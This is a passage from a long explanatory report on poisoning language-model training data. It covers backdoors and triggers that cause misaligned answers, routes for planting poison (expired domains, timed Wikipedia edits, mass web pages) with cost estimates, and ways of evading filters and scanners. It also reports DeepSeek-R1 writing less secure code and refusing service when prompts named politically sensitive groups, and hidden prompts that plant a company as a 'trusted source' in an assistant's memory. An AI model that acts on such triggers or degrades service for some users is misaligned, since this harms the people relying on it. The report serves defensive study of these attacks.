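Adding a lot of clean data therefore reduced the problem only slightly when the cue was present. Training on the clean data afterwards worked much better. When GPT-4o was trained on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 ordinary conversations, 0.41 per cent of its answers were misaligned even with the cue. As with Zhan and colleagues' coding agents, later supervised training removed most but not all of the effect.

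The cue can be unrelated to code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The resulting GPT-4o model answered properly when a user complained of being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

A small number of examples can be enough to produce such a split. Dubiński and colleagues describe a dataset with about 3,000 harmless answers and 90 that matched details of Hitler's life, such as his favourite composer. The questions for those 90 all asked for the answer in an unusual format. After training, GPT-4.1 behaved normally when the format was absent. When it was present, the model said it was Hitler 31 per cent of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11 per cent of general questions, so the format triggered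 behaviour that went well beyond the content of the 90 answers.

### Would the side effects expose a poisoner?

Emergent misalignment could alert defenders to an attack. A poisoner who wants only insecure code would presumably prefer a model that is otherwise polite and honest. If the poison also makes the model praise dictators, someone will complain, and the developer may find the planted code while looking for the cause.

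But the warning would be weak in a realistic attack, because the poisoned examples would be mixed with clean ones. Dubiński and colleagues asked each model eight general questions, 100 times each. A developer who did the same with GPT-4o trained on data containing 20 per cent insecure code would see at most about three misaligned answers in 800. With the Python cue, the developer would see about 178. An auditor who suspects poisoned code should therefore ask about topics such as history, money and medicine, with the questions formatted to look like programming.

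Even this effect may not appear at the poisoning rates that attackers use. The smallest share of insecure code at which Dubiński and colleagues report it is 5 per cent, 25 times the poisoning rate in Aghakhani and colleagues' code-completion attacks. Code planted in public repositories might also affect a model's general behaviour less, because it shows what programmers write rather than how an assistant treats the person it is helping, but none of these experiments tested that.

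An attacker can hide the side effects further by adding a trigger and many normal examples. Mada included similar code from other operating systems, without the extra line, so that his models would react only to the Linux kernel. Any wider change in such a model might appear only in kernel work, where people ask for code repairs and rarely raise unrelated topics such as medicine. Because his extra line was harmless, the experiment doesn't show whether a real weakness would have spread.

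## Has this happened outside the laboratory, and could it?

As of early December 2026, nobody appeared to have publicly confirmed a case of an outsider's poisoned training data making a released language model worse in general, blocking one of its tasks or making it write insecure code. But there is good evidence that outsiders could get material into the datasets developers use, and some people say openly that they are trying.

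### Buying a place in a dataset

Most laboratory studies assume that the attacker can change some of the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked how someone could do this without breaking into anything.

Some image datasets contain only the web addresses of millions of pictures and a caption for each, so users download the pictures from the original sites. If the owner of a site lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy the name and put different pictures at the old addresses. The buyer then controls which pictures later users download from those addresses, but can't change the captions, which are stored in the dataset.

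An attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of the LAION-400M dataset, or about 40,000 pictures, by buying expired domains for 60 dollars a year. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and even on the day it came out, 0.1 per cent of its pictures were linked to expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than 1,000 dollars.

To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains for each and logged the requests. In six months they counted over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but the researchers returned only an error message. They also trained an image-recognition model on a private copy of LAION-400M with 1,000 altered pictures, and it mislabelled their chosen picture in 60 per cent of cases.

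Expired domains matter less for models that learn only from text, because their developers often use stored copies of websites. To poison a stored copy, an attacker has to have the malicious text on the website when somebody copies it.

### The 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. But when Carlini and colleagues did their study, Wikipedia published a full copy of its English edition twice a month, and a bad edit that was online when its article was copied stayed in that copy permanently. The copying took nearly a day and went through the articles in a fixed order, so the researchers could usually predict to within about half an hour when a given article would be copied. Without making any edits themselves, they used these predictions and records of how quickly volunteers had undone past edits to estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5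 per cent of the articles in one copy. Their estimates for the other language editions they examined ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent.

It is easy to misread the 6.5 per cent as a share of Wikipedia's text. It counts articles, and an article with one false sentence counts as much as one that is false throughout. The estimate also assumes that the attacker tries to edit every article and that nobody blocks him, which the researchers consider unrealistic. A more useful way to read the figure is as a cautious estimate of the chance that one well-timed edit gets into the copy. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 altered articles would need

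250 / 0.065 ≈ 3,850 edits

within about a day, and somebody would surely notice.

Wikipedia made up 1.5 per cent of The Pile, so an attacker who replaced the full text of 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's articles would have controlled about 0.1 per cent of the corpus. Zhang and colleagues assumed the same share for the main experiments in their pretraining study, so their attacker was very capable.

### What the datasets' keepers changed

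Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all the datasets about the problem, and six of the datasets now come with checksums for their pictures. The researchers also gave the most popular download tool an option to reject any picture that doesn't match its checksum. This stops the expired-domain attack, but it would probably also discard far more good pictures than bad ones. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 but only 1.1 million matched the originals, and most of the mismatched ones had presumably just been resized or compressed. Three datasets that appeared after the first version of the study had no checksums.

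The researchers suggested copying Wikipedia's articles in random order, or holding each copy back for a day so that volunteers could correct it. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50 to 90 per cent. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the study doesn't report any change to the copying.

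Neither remedy works for the web as a whole. Volunteers don't review what people put on their own websites, and no trusted earlier copy exists to compare a new page with.

### From a published page to a training example

A website owner who sees an AI company's crawler in his server's logs knows only that a program has fetched the page. The company may be fetching pages for a search service, or it may collect them for training and then discard them. For one dataset in the domain experiment, 2,401 internet addresses requested pictures in a typical month, but only 64 behaved like someone downloading the whole dataset. Even the people using those 64 addresses may never have trained a model on it.

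The number of planted pages that end up in the training data is roughly

E = N × c × f × u

where N is the number of pages published, c the share that the crawler collects, f the share of those that pass the quality filter, and u the share left after the developer removes near-duplicates. Suppose the crawler collects half, the filter keeps one in ten, as OLMo 2's did with general web pages, and half of the rest are near-duplicates. The attacker then has to publish 10,000 pages to get 250 into the training data. That is 40 times the work, but with a language model to write them, it is still cheap.

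The bigger obstacle is that pages by one author tend to resemble one another, so a filter that rejects one will probably reject most of them. If each page has a one-in-ten chance of getting through, there could be a one-in-ten chance that nearly all of them do and a nine-in-ten chance that hardly any do. The attacker can't easily find out which has happened until the developer releases the model, and perhaps not even then.

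Removing duplicates can even help an attacker. Suppose 300 of the 500 honest pages about the invented Tidewheel library are copies of the same manual, while the 1,000 planted pages all differ from one another. If the developer keeps only one copy of the manual, 201 honest pages remain, and the planted pages' share of the total rises from 67 to 83 per cent.

Some poison also has no feature that would make a filter reject it. Hu and colleagues' poison for coding agents looked like ordinary commit messages, the notes programmers attach to their changes, according to 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

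### People who say they are poisoning AI

A project called Poison Fountain began in January 2026 with the stated aim "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Futurism reports that it asks website owners to hide links on their pages that lead crawlers to an almost endless supply of bad training data, mainly code with logic errors and other bugs. An unnamed source told the technology news site The Register that the project's members work for major American AI companies. If so, they may know better than most people what kinds of bad data get past filters.

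The project has published no measurement of its effect on any model, and it is attempting general damage, the hardest of the three harms to cause. General damage requires poisoning a sizeable percentage of the corpus, so even an endless supply of text would do little unless very many websites take part and developers keep what they collect. Buggy code should get past a filter more easily than random characters because it looks more like real training data. But real repositories also contain many bugs, and it isn't clear that adding more would make a model much worse.

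By August, the idea had become a movement. Its goal, according to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, is to feed future models so much false or corrupted material that people stop finding them useful. A Reddit group devoted to poisoning had gained 46,000 followers since January. Its members posted as a joke that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026, and for a while the AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo repeated it as fact.

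AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) presents this as a language model absorbing false information. It was probably poisoned retrieval, because a search summary normally draws on pages that the search engine finds when someone asks the question. People who asked whether the president was dead still got the wrong answer. Poisoned retrieval may also explain an example from *AI poisoning*, a Polish blog post by Wilkowski (2026). As late as February, Google's AI Overviews described a cat that wore a top hat and spoke Cantonese.

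Wilkowski doubts that such stunts amount to resistance. He argues that an attack would matter only if it made AI systems useless in general, or at least for some critical uses. He also discusses tools that alter artists' pictures to protect them from image generators, including Nightshade, which Shan and colleagues built. An artist has to choose one form of protection before publishing a picture, while anyone who wants to copy the style can then try several ways around it, and resizing the picture may be enough. Souly and colleagues similarly argued that a defender against poisoned text benefits from moving second.

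Some businesses simply want AI assistants to recommend them. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (2026) reports that Microsoft examined 60 days of links in emails and found 50 different hidden prompts from 31 companies. The prompts were behind "summarise with AI" buttons and instructed the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft calls this "AI recommendation poisoning", but it targets the assistant's memory of one user and doesn't change the training data.

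### DeepSeek and the politically sensitive customer

The best-documented misbehaviour of a released model appeared in tests by the American security company CrowdStrike. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes how the company's researchers gave 50 programming tasks to DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion weights from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They tried each task with 121 versions of an introductory instruction, most of which named a customer or place irrelevant to the task, and repeated every prompt five times. They used another language model to assess whether the code was secure, and its assessments matched a human reviewer's on 91 per cent of a sample of 85 answers.

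When the instruction contained no such mention, 19 per cent of the model's code was vulnerable. When it said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure was 27.2 per cent. The rise was 8.2 percentage points, which CrowdStrike describes in relative terms as an increase of almost 50 per cent.

Each version of the instruction produced 250 answers, so the Tibet figure means 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the usual rate. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, one or two differences this large could occur by chance among 120 comparisons. The overall pattern is more convincing than this one number, because the versions that led to significantly less secure code included mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, all sensitive subjects for the Chinese government.

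The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, in 45 per cent of cases, whereas Western models almost always complied. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in some of these cases it planned the program in detail and then declined to help. CrowdStrike ran the model without the filters that DeepSeek may use in its app, so the refusals must come from the weights.

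In terms of the three harms, the refusals deny one group of customers a service that everyone else receives, and the weaker code is a loss of output integrity. The OECD's register of AI incidents lists the tests on similar grounds, because the biased outputs affected "code quality and availability" (*DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups*, 2025). The entry classifies the effect but doesn't establish its cause.

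CrowdStrike says it can't determine the cause either, but it thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain names with something bad. The weaker code would then be a side effect, a form of emergent misalignment. Poisoning by an outsider could produce similar results, and tests of a model's output can't show who shaped its training data, but the study contains no evidence of poisoning.

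The tests also included a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training a 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama on R1's answers. This model often showed even stronger biases. If it learned them from those answers, a harmful pattern passed from one model to another through training data that nobody had planted for that purpose.

### One claim of poisoned code

The AI security company Lakera describes a case, which it calls "Basilisk Venom", that would fit the definition of data poisoning much better. According to Lakera, researchers documented in January 2025 how hidden prompts in code comments on GitHub had poisoned a fine-tuned DeepSeek model. A single account from a company that sells protection against such attacks is weak evidence. Convincing evidence would have to include a copy of the contaminated files, proof that the model trained on them, and a comparison with a model that didn't.

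The table grades the public cases by how much anyone has shown.

| Case | Effect on a model in use | Is the effect in the weights? | Did planted training data cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | None measured | Unknown | Unknown |
| False report of Trump's death | Yes, for a while | Probably not | Probably not: the search engine found planted posts |
| Hidden promotional prompts | Varied between assistants | No | No |
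| DeepSeek-R1's code and refusals | Yes | Yes | No sign of it |
| "Basilisk Venom" | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed by one security company |

Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay comes closer than any of these, because users did change what it learned. But Tay kept learning from conversations after its release, which made it much easier to influence than a model that developers train in advance.

### What the lack of cases is worth

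Overviews of the subject mostly cite experiments. A December 2026 ITPro article gives the 250-document result as its main evidence and names no confirmed case of a language model harmed through its training data. *Data poisoning*, a guide from Vectra AI, another security company, says that none of the analyst reports or surveys it checked gives a figure for how often poisoning happens. The guide still argues that the threat "is no longer theoretical", but its examples are the malware in a popular Hugging Face repository, which had nothing to do with training data, and Alber and colleagues' laboratory experiment.

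Carlini and colleagues looked for an attack by searching two image datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. In one dataset they found a single match, a speculator who showed advertisements at the old addresses. They found none in the other, but they could check only a few thousand of its more than four million domains with altered pictures.

How much a lack of reports tells us depends on how visible the harm would be. Suppose that each successful attack has a probability r of becoming public, independently of the others. The probability that n attacks produce no report at all is

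(1 − r)^n

If half of all attacks that broadly damaged a released model became public, the chance of ten such attacks all going unreported would be about one in a thousand. If only 5 per cent of hidden backdoors became public, the chance of ten all staying secret would be about 60 per cent. These rates are guesses, but broad damage surely becomes public more often than hidden backdoors do. The lack of public reports is therefore fairly good evidence that nobody has ruined a well-known model, but poor evidence that no model contains a backdoor.

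A backdoor becomes public only if several unlikely things happen. Somebody has to encounter the trigger, notice that the answer is wrong and suspect something other than an ordinary mistake. The developer then has to find the planted text among trillions of tokens and be willing to disclose it. Outsiders can rarely check, because most companies keep their training data secret. A lack of public reports is therefore weak evidence either way, since we would expect it whether attacks had stayed hidden or nobody had tried.

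### How likely is an attack?

One reason to expect a poisoning attack outside the laboratory is that text costs almost nothing to produce, and training corpora are too large for anyone to read. A few hundred documents can plant a simple backdoor, and Hu and colleagues found that later clean training doesn't always remove a backdoor. The Reddit group also shows that enough people are willing to try, even if most of them are joking.

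However, an attacker outside the company can't be sure that planted text will get into a model. He can't see the filters or the later training, and he can't test the attack on the real model until it is released, perhaps a year after he published his pages. The backdoors that were easiest to plant only produced gibberish, which makes no money, and more profitable behaviour was harder to plant. Criminals also have quicker options, such as stolen passwords, prompt injection or tampered downloads.

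The argument that attackers have easier routes is convincing for criminals who want to break into a particular company, but it is weaker when the same text can serve two purposes. A company already has a reason to fill the web with praise for its own product, because search engines and AI summaries will pick it up straight away. If the pages stay online, they may also end up in the next model's training data at no extra cost, even if the company doesn't intend it. The same applies to planted code that other programmers copy, or to a false claim about a little-known rival. If poisoned data has already affected a released model, it probably happened this way, on a subject as little known as Tidewheel.

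## How can the damage be detected, traced and repaired?

Defences against poisoning can act on the training data, the finished model or its output during use, or they can respond after something has gone wrong, but none of them covers all three harms.

| Defence | Worse in general | Fails at one task | Insecure code after a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the data | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
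| Tests on held-out questions | Strong | Only if a test covers the task | Very weak |
| Scanning the model for hidden behaviour | None | Mostly untested | Good for known weaknesses and fixed triggers |
| Checking output and limiting agents | Little | Little, unless someone counts refusals | Good for recognisable weaknesses |
| Tracing a bad answer to its source | None | Untested | Very good in tests |

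### Before training

A provenance record shows where each document came from, who supplied it and when. It doesn't show whether a document is poisoned, so it can't detect any of the three harms on its own, but it makes a later clean-up much easier. If the garden shops' agency had recorded who wrote each conversation, then as soon as one "blue heron" answer came to light, the shops could have deleted everything by the employee who wrote it, without having to recognise the other 49.

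Hashes, or checksums, guard against all three harms if an attacker tampers with a finished dataset, but they don't help if the data was poisoned from the start.

Filtering works best against attacks that aim to degrade a model's general performance, because their effect depends on the share of bad text in the corpus. If poisoned documents made up 1 per cent of the corpus, a filter that removed 99 per cent of them and kept all the clean ones would reduce their share to about 0.01 per cent, which should do no measurable general harm.

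The same filter gives much less protection against a backdoor, which depends on how many poisoned documents survive. If the attacker needs k survivors and the filter removes a share r, he has to plant

N = k / (1 − r)

documents. With Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 and a filter that removes 99 per cent, N is 25,000. At 1,680 tokens each, that is 42 million tokens. At the five dollars per million tokens that Alber and colleagues paid, the whole set would cost about 210 dollars.

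The formula assumes that the filter judges each document separately, which is unrealistic if the planted documents resemble one another. Deduplication forces the attacker to write 25,000 different documents instead of copying one, though a language model can write them. A developer could also count unusual strings and investigate any that suddenly appear in thousands of documents, but this wouldn't expose a trigger made of ordinary words.

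For a blocked task, how much the filter helps depends on how much honest text there is. Only 500 honest pages discuss the Tidewheel library. If the filter removed 990 of the 1,000 planted pages, the remaining ten would make up only 2 per cent of the text on the library. To restore the original effect, the attacker would have to publish 100,000 pages, and a developer who tracks the number of pages on each subject would almost certainly notice.

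### Searching a finished model

Held-out tests catch a general decline in performance as long as the attacker couldn't reach the test material. They catch a blocked task only if somebody thought to test it, and a backdoor only if a test happens to contain the trigger. Scanners are designed to find what these tests miss by searching a model for behaviour that ordinary questions don't bring out.

*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeScan, a scanner for code models that the team first published in March. Yan also led the work on CodeBreaker, the attack that disguises insecure code so that scanners miss it. CodeScan is a black-box tool, so the user only has to send the model prompts and read its answers.

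Once a poisoned model has written the first token of the planted code, it usually writes the rest, even without the trigger. CodeScan therefore takes 20 unfinished programs that normally lead to secure code, adds the same token to the end of each, and lets the model continue. It then repeats this with the next token in the vocabulary.

For each token, CodeScan compares the 20 continuations line by line and groups those with the same structure, ignoring details such as variable names. If there are K groups and group i holds a share pᵢ of the continuations, their entropy is

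H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

H is zero when every continuation has the same structure and highest, at log₂ K, when the K groups are equally large. CodeScan follows up a structure if its group has more than five members and is at least twice the size of the next largest. Otherwise it continues only if H is at most 85 per cent of the maximum. It would therefore continue with groups of 16, 2, 1 and 1, but not with four groups of five.

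Harmless code can recur too, because a list of the months looks much the same in any program. So a language model, GPT-5 mini, then checks whether the recurring code contains the weakness the user is looking for.

The researchers tested CodeScan on 84 poisoned models of about 7 billion weights, 27 clean models of similar size and six larger poisoned ones. The tests covered three weaknesses and four kinds of attack, including CodeBreaker. CodeScan flagged all 84 of the smaller poisoned models, and its precision figures imply that it recovered the right code from 81. It wrongly flagged 7.4 per cent of the clean models, while BAIT, an earlier scanner designed for ordinary language, wrongly flagged 70 per cent. A CodeScan scan took just under an hour on average.

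This false alarm rate applies to a scan for one weakness. If a company scans a clean model for ten weaknesses and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.074)^10 ≈ 54 per cent

With only 27 clean models in the test, the rate itself is also quite uncertain.

CodeScan can find only weaknesses that the user names in advance and has suitable prompts for. Log injection would be hard to detect because nearly all unpoisoned models write code that allows it, so few prompts reliably lead to secure code. An attacker can also plant several differently structured versions of one weakness. In a test with three versions, CodeScan missed one, but the variety weakened the attack. Even with the trigger, the missed version appeared among the model's first five suggestions only twice.

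### Recovering the trigger from the weights

*The Trigger in the Haystack*, a study by Microsoft researchers, presents a scanner that needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or of what it does. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the researchers found that poisoned models memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gives the model nothing except the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it write, repeating this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its tokens. It then collects strings that keep recurring in the output and gives each candidate trigger x a score:

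L(x) = average over test prompts of ( γ·A + δ·H + ζ·D )

A measures the model's attention to the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt. H is mainly the uncertainty of the model's output, and D measures how likely the model is to still give its usual answer. The Greek letters set the importance of each part. A real trigger should make all three low, because a poisoned model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt and gives a predictable answer that differs from its normal one. Finally, the scanner adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts to test whether any changes the model's behaviour.

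When the backdoor produced a fixed sentence, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20 per cent. The scanner also found five of six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger. In one of these five, the string it recovered didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the share of insecure programs. Many of the poisoned models reacted to part of their trigger, so a rough reconstruction was often enough to detect them. An attacker could make detection harder by training the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

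The researchers didn't test the scanner on gibberish or refusals. Gibberish might well escape it, because random characters make the output less predictable, which would raise H instead of lowering it. Refusals are predictable, but the trigger for a blocked task is often a subject rather than a fixed string. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences and notes that it doesn't work on models that users can reach only over the internet.

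Triggers based on meaning have proved difficult for other methods too. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests whether poisoned models leak their triggers, using a backdoor that reacts to an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to the backdoor. The procedure was simpler than Microsoft's, so this result is weak evidence about the full scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what the backdoor did and had to find only the trigger. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

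Two other approaches are at an earlier stage. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looked for triggers without running the model and recovered part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. In eight models whose training penalised the pattern that reveals the trigger, the overall ranking no longer put the trigger first, although traces of it remained. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

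To detect edited weights, Microsoft advises companies to compare every checkpoint with the base model it supposedly came from, Help Net Security reports. Ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes to many weights, while an edit like Lazarus makes large changes to a few. The comparison would probably miss data poisoning, because training on poisoned data also spreads its changes across many weights. Microsoft also suggests that AI agents could search for suspicious edits. Kirkwood, the security chief at Exabeam, objects in ITPro that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false alarm rates or costs for this approach.

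### While the model is in use

Static analysis and code review have an advantage over scanning a model because they don't require anyone to work out where a weakness came from. A reviewer who finds an outdated cipher can replace it, whether an attacker planted it or the model picked up a common mistake. But these checks don't help a customer whose requests the model refuses.

Newer language models may review code better than the tools that CodeBreaker fooled. Yan and colleagues produced 300 disguised programs with 15 kinds of weakness. The table shows how often each model identified the weakness in the half of the programs that were disguised specifically to get past GPT-4.

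| Model | Not told what to look for | Asked about the right weakness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 94.7% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.7% | 100% |

All 300 programs were insecure, so this test couldn't measure false alarms. A model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100 per cent in the last column. Attackers can also adapt their disguises to newer models. To test this, the researchers used GPT-5 to write code that GPT-5 itself failed to flag, then trained a model on it. CodeScan still recovered the planted code.

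When an agent runs commands itself, a review may come too late. Microsoft, according to Help Net Security, recommends that companies give an agent only the permissions it needs, run its code in a sandbox (an isolated environment), restrict the outside servers it can contact, and require human approval for high-impact actions. These limits work even if no one knows the trigger. Boisvert and colleagues' agents couldn't have sent customers' details to an unknown server if they had been unable to contact one.

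But limits on permissions don't help when the harmful action looks like part of the job. The garden shops' agent has to be able to change delivery addresses, so permissions can't block the 40 false changes without also blocking the real ones. Staff could approve each change, but they would then be doing much of the work the agent was supposed to save them.

Detecting a loss of availability requires a different kind of monitoring. An operator could measure the perplexity of each answer and send the request to another model if the answer looks like gibberish. The operator could also find blocked tasks by counting refusals separately for each customer and subject.

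### Tracing a bad completion to its source

Once a user has reported an insecure suggestion, the developer has something specific to search for. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, present CodeTracer, a tool that searches the fine-tuning data for the examples that taught the model the bad behaviour. (They are a different team from the Gao and colleagues who studied answers that do not stop.)

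CodeTracer works in three stages. A language model, GPT-4.1 by default, reads the reported prompt and completion and writes a "fingerprint", a structured description of the unsafe behaviour without superficial details. Next, a second model converts the bad code and each function in the training files into lists of numbers, which are close together when the code is similar. A file d containing the functions d₁ to dₙ gets the score

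score(d) = max over i of sim( f(c), f(dᵢ) )

where c is the bad code, f is the conversion into numbers, and sim measures how similar two lists are. Because the score depends on the most similar function, an attacker can't hide one bad function by surrounding it with many harmless ones. CodeTracer keeps the 500 files with the highest scores. In the last stage, GPT-4.1 compares each of these with the fingerprint and decides whether it contains the same unsafe logic.

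The main tests covered eight attacks and three weaknesses: web pages that run untrusted input, connections that skip certificate checks, and services open to every network the machine is on. The researchers usually hid 20 poisoned examples among 80,000 clean ones. They report that CodeTracer missed less than 3 per cent of the poisoned examples, although two of their 24 results round to 3 per cent. The ten other tracing methods they tested missed between 17 and 100 per cent. After the researchers removed the examples CodeTracer found, the attacks succeeded in at most 3 per cent of cases.

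Each trace took about 47 seconds and cost 33 cents. CodeTracer also worked with 8 million clean examples, and it worked when attackers padded the bad functions with filler or added comments meant to mislead the language model.

In one test, about two thirds of the files CodeTracer flagged were clean. It wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files, a false alarm rate of 0.05 per cent, but there were just 20 poisoned files to find. The rate could never have been high, because CodeTracer passes only 500 files, about 0.6 per cent of the total, to its last stage.

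Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* adds that the three weaknesses in the test are also common in ordinary code. A low false alarm rate is therefore meaningful only if the clean files included plenty of code with these weaknesses. False alarms hardly matter when cleaning a dataset, since losing 40 unpoisoned files does no harm, and removing them may even help if they contain the same mistake. They are a serious problem for a company trying to identify its attacker, because most of the suspects could be programmers who made an honest error.

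CodeTracer also depends on honest reports. Someone could invent a bad completion to get another person's code removed, so Gao and colleagues suggest that a human review reports before any code is removed. The developer must also have kept the training data, and the study didn't cover poison in pretraining. When a model's performance declines generally, there is no single bad answer from which to start the search. A similar search could start from a refusal and might find the examples behind it, but nobody has tested CodeTracer on refusals.

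The researchers also tried to find the poison without starting from a reported completion. Static analysis failed on disguised code, and neither a language model nor a method that groups similar examples could reliably tell poisoned files from clean ones. The language model's failure seems to conflict with Yan and colleagues' results, but their benchmark contained only insecure programs, whereas a filter has to find a few bad files among thousands of good ones.

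### Choosing a repair

| Repair | What the developer needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Further clean training | Clean data, preferably close to the damaged behaviour | May leave the backdoor inactive but intact |
| Editing the model | The weights, and often examples with the trigger | Little evidence beyond small models |
| Removing the poison and retraining | The training data and a way to find the poison in it | Slow and expensive after pretraining |
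| Rolling back | A checkpoint from before the poison | Loses all later training |

Further training on clean data is the easiest repair to start because the developer doesn't have to find the poison. Its results are unpredictable, as the experiments on persistence showed. Success is also hard to test when nobody knows the trigger, because a repaired model and one with a working backdoor answer ordinary questions the same way.

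Editing the model targets the backdoor more directly. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switch to French or German after a trigger. It looks for features (patterns of activity inside the network) that distinguish triggered prompts from normal ones. Switching off some of these features suppressed the behaviour, but the features that detected the trigger best were not always the ones that controlled the response. A developer could therefore remove an obvious sign of the backdoor and leave it working. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) tests another repair of this kind on two models with 4 billion weights. One of the backdoors made the model refuse requests, so this is one of the few repairs tested against a loss of availability.

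Removing the poison and training again is the most thorough option if the developer can find all of it. The cost depends mostly on the stage the poison entered. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned their 117 models in about 2,800 hours on a single H100, a processor widely used for AI, which is roughly a day per model. For pretraining, a common rule of thumb is

operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

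Retraining the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model on its 4 trillion tokens would take about 1.7 × 10²³ operations. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, one processor would need about 13 years, and a thousand would need about five days. The fine-tuning would then have to be repeated.

Rolling back is quicker and works well when the poison arrived late and the developer knows when. The garden shops could return to the model they had before they bought the agency's conversations. Rolling back is far less useful when the poison is spread through pretraining. In Souly and colleagues' models with 500 poisoned documents, a checkpoint from before the gibberish backdoor formed would have completed at most a quarter of the training and would already have learned from about 100 of those documents.

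All these repairs reduce availability unless the operator keeps running the suspected model at a known risk. AI News notes that Microsoft's scanner detects backdoors but does not remove them, so the main option after a positive result is to discard the model. Users then lose access to it whether it was poisoned or the result was a false alarm.

The repair can also interrupt more work than the backdoor would have. Suppose a trigger appears in one of every 10,000 requests to an assistant, and the company takes the assistant offline for three days to repair it. Over a year of steady use, the backdoor would affect 0.01 per cent of requests and the repair 0.8 per cent, about 80 times as many. The company may still be right to withdraw the assistant, since one stolen customer database could cost more than three days without it. The company can reduce the loss by keeping an older, trusted version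 ready, and can use records of where the data came from to help decide which version to trust.

### What the law requires and what agencies advise

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act explicitly covers data poisoning. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, must make them suitably accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data or on pretrained components, including downloaded ones. The article doesn't prescribe a particular filter or scanner, or set a detection rate.

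The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the original law that came into force on 27 July 2026, gave providers of high-risk systems more time to comply, according to The National Law Review. For systems that are high-risk because of their use, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028 instead of in August 2027. The duties would usually not apply to an ordinary coding assistant or a garden shop's chatbot, even though most poisoning experiments concern models of that kind.

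In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and their partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published voluntary guidance for a wider group of organisations. *AI Data Security* recommends using reliable sources, tracking provenance, and protecting data with hashes and digital signatures, which show who approved a version of a dataset. It also recommends looking for anomalies and cleaning data before training.

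Vassilev and colleagues warn in the NIST taxonomy that known mitigations have limits and few have theoretical guarantees. They advise organisations to look beyond technical defences and decide how much of the remaining risk they can accept for each system.
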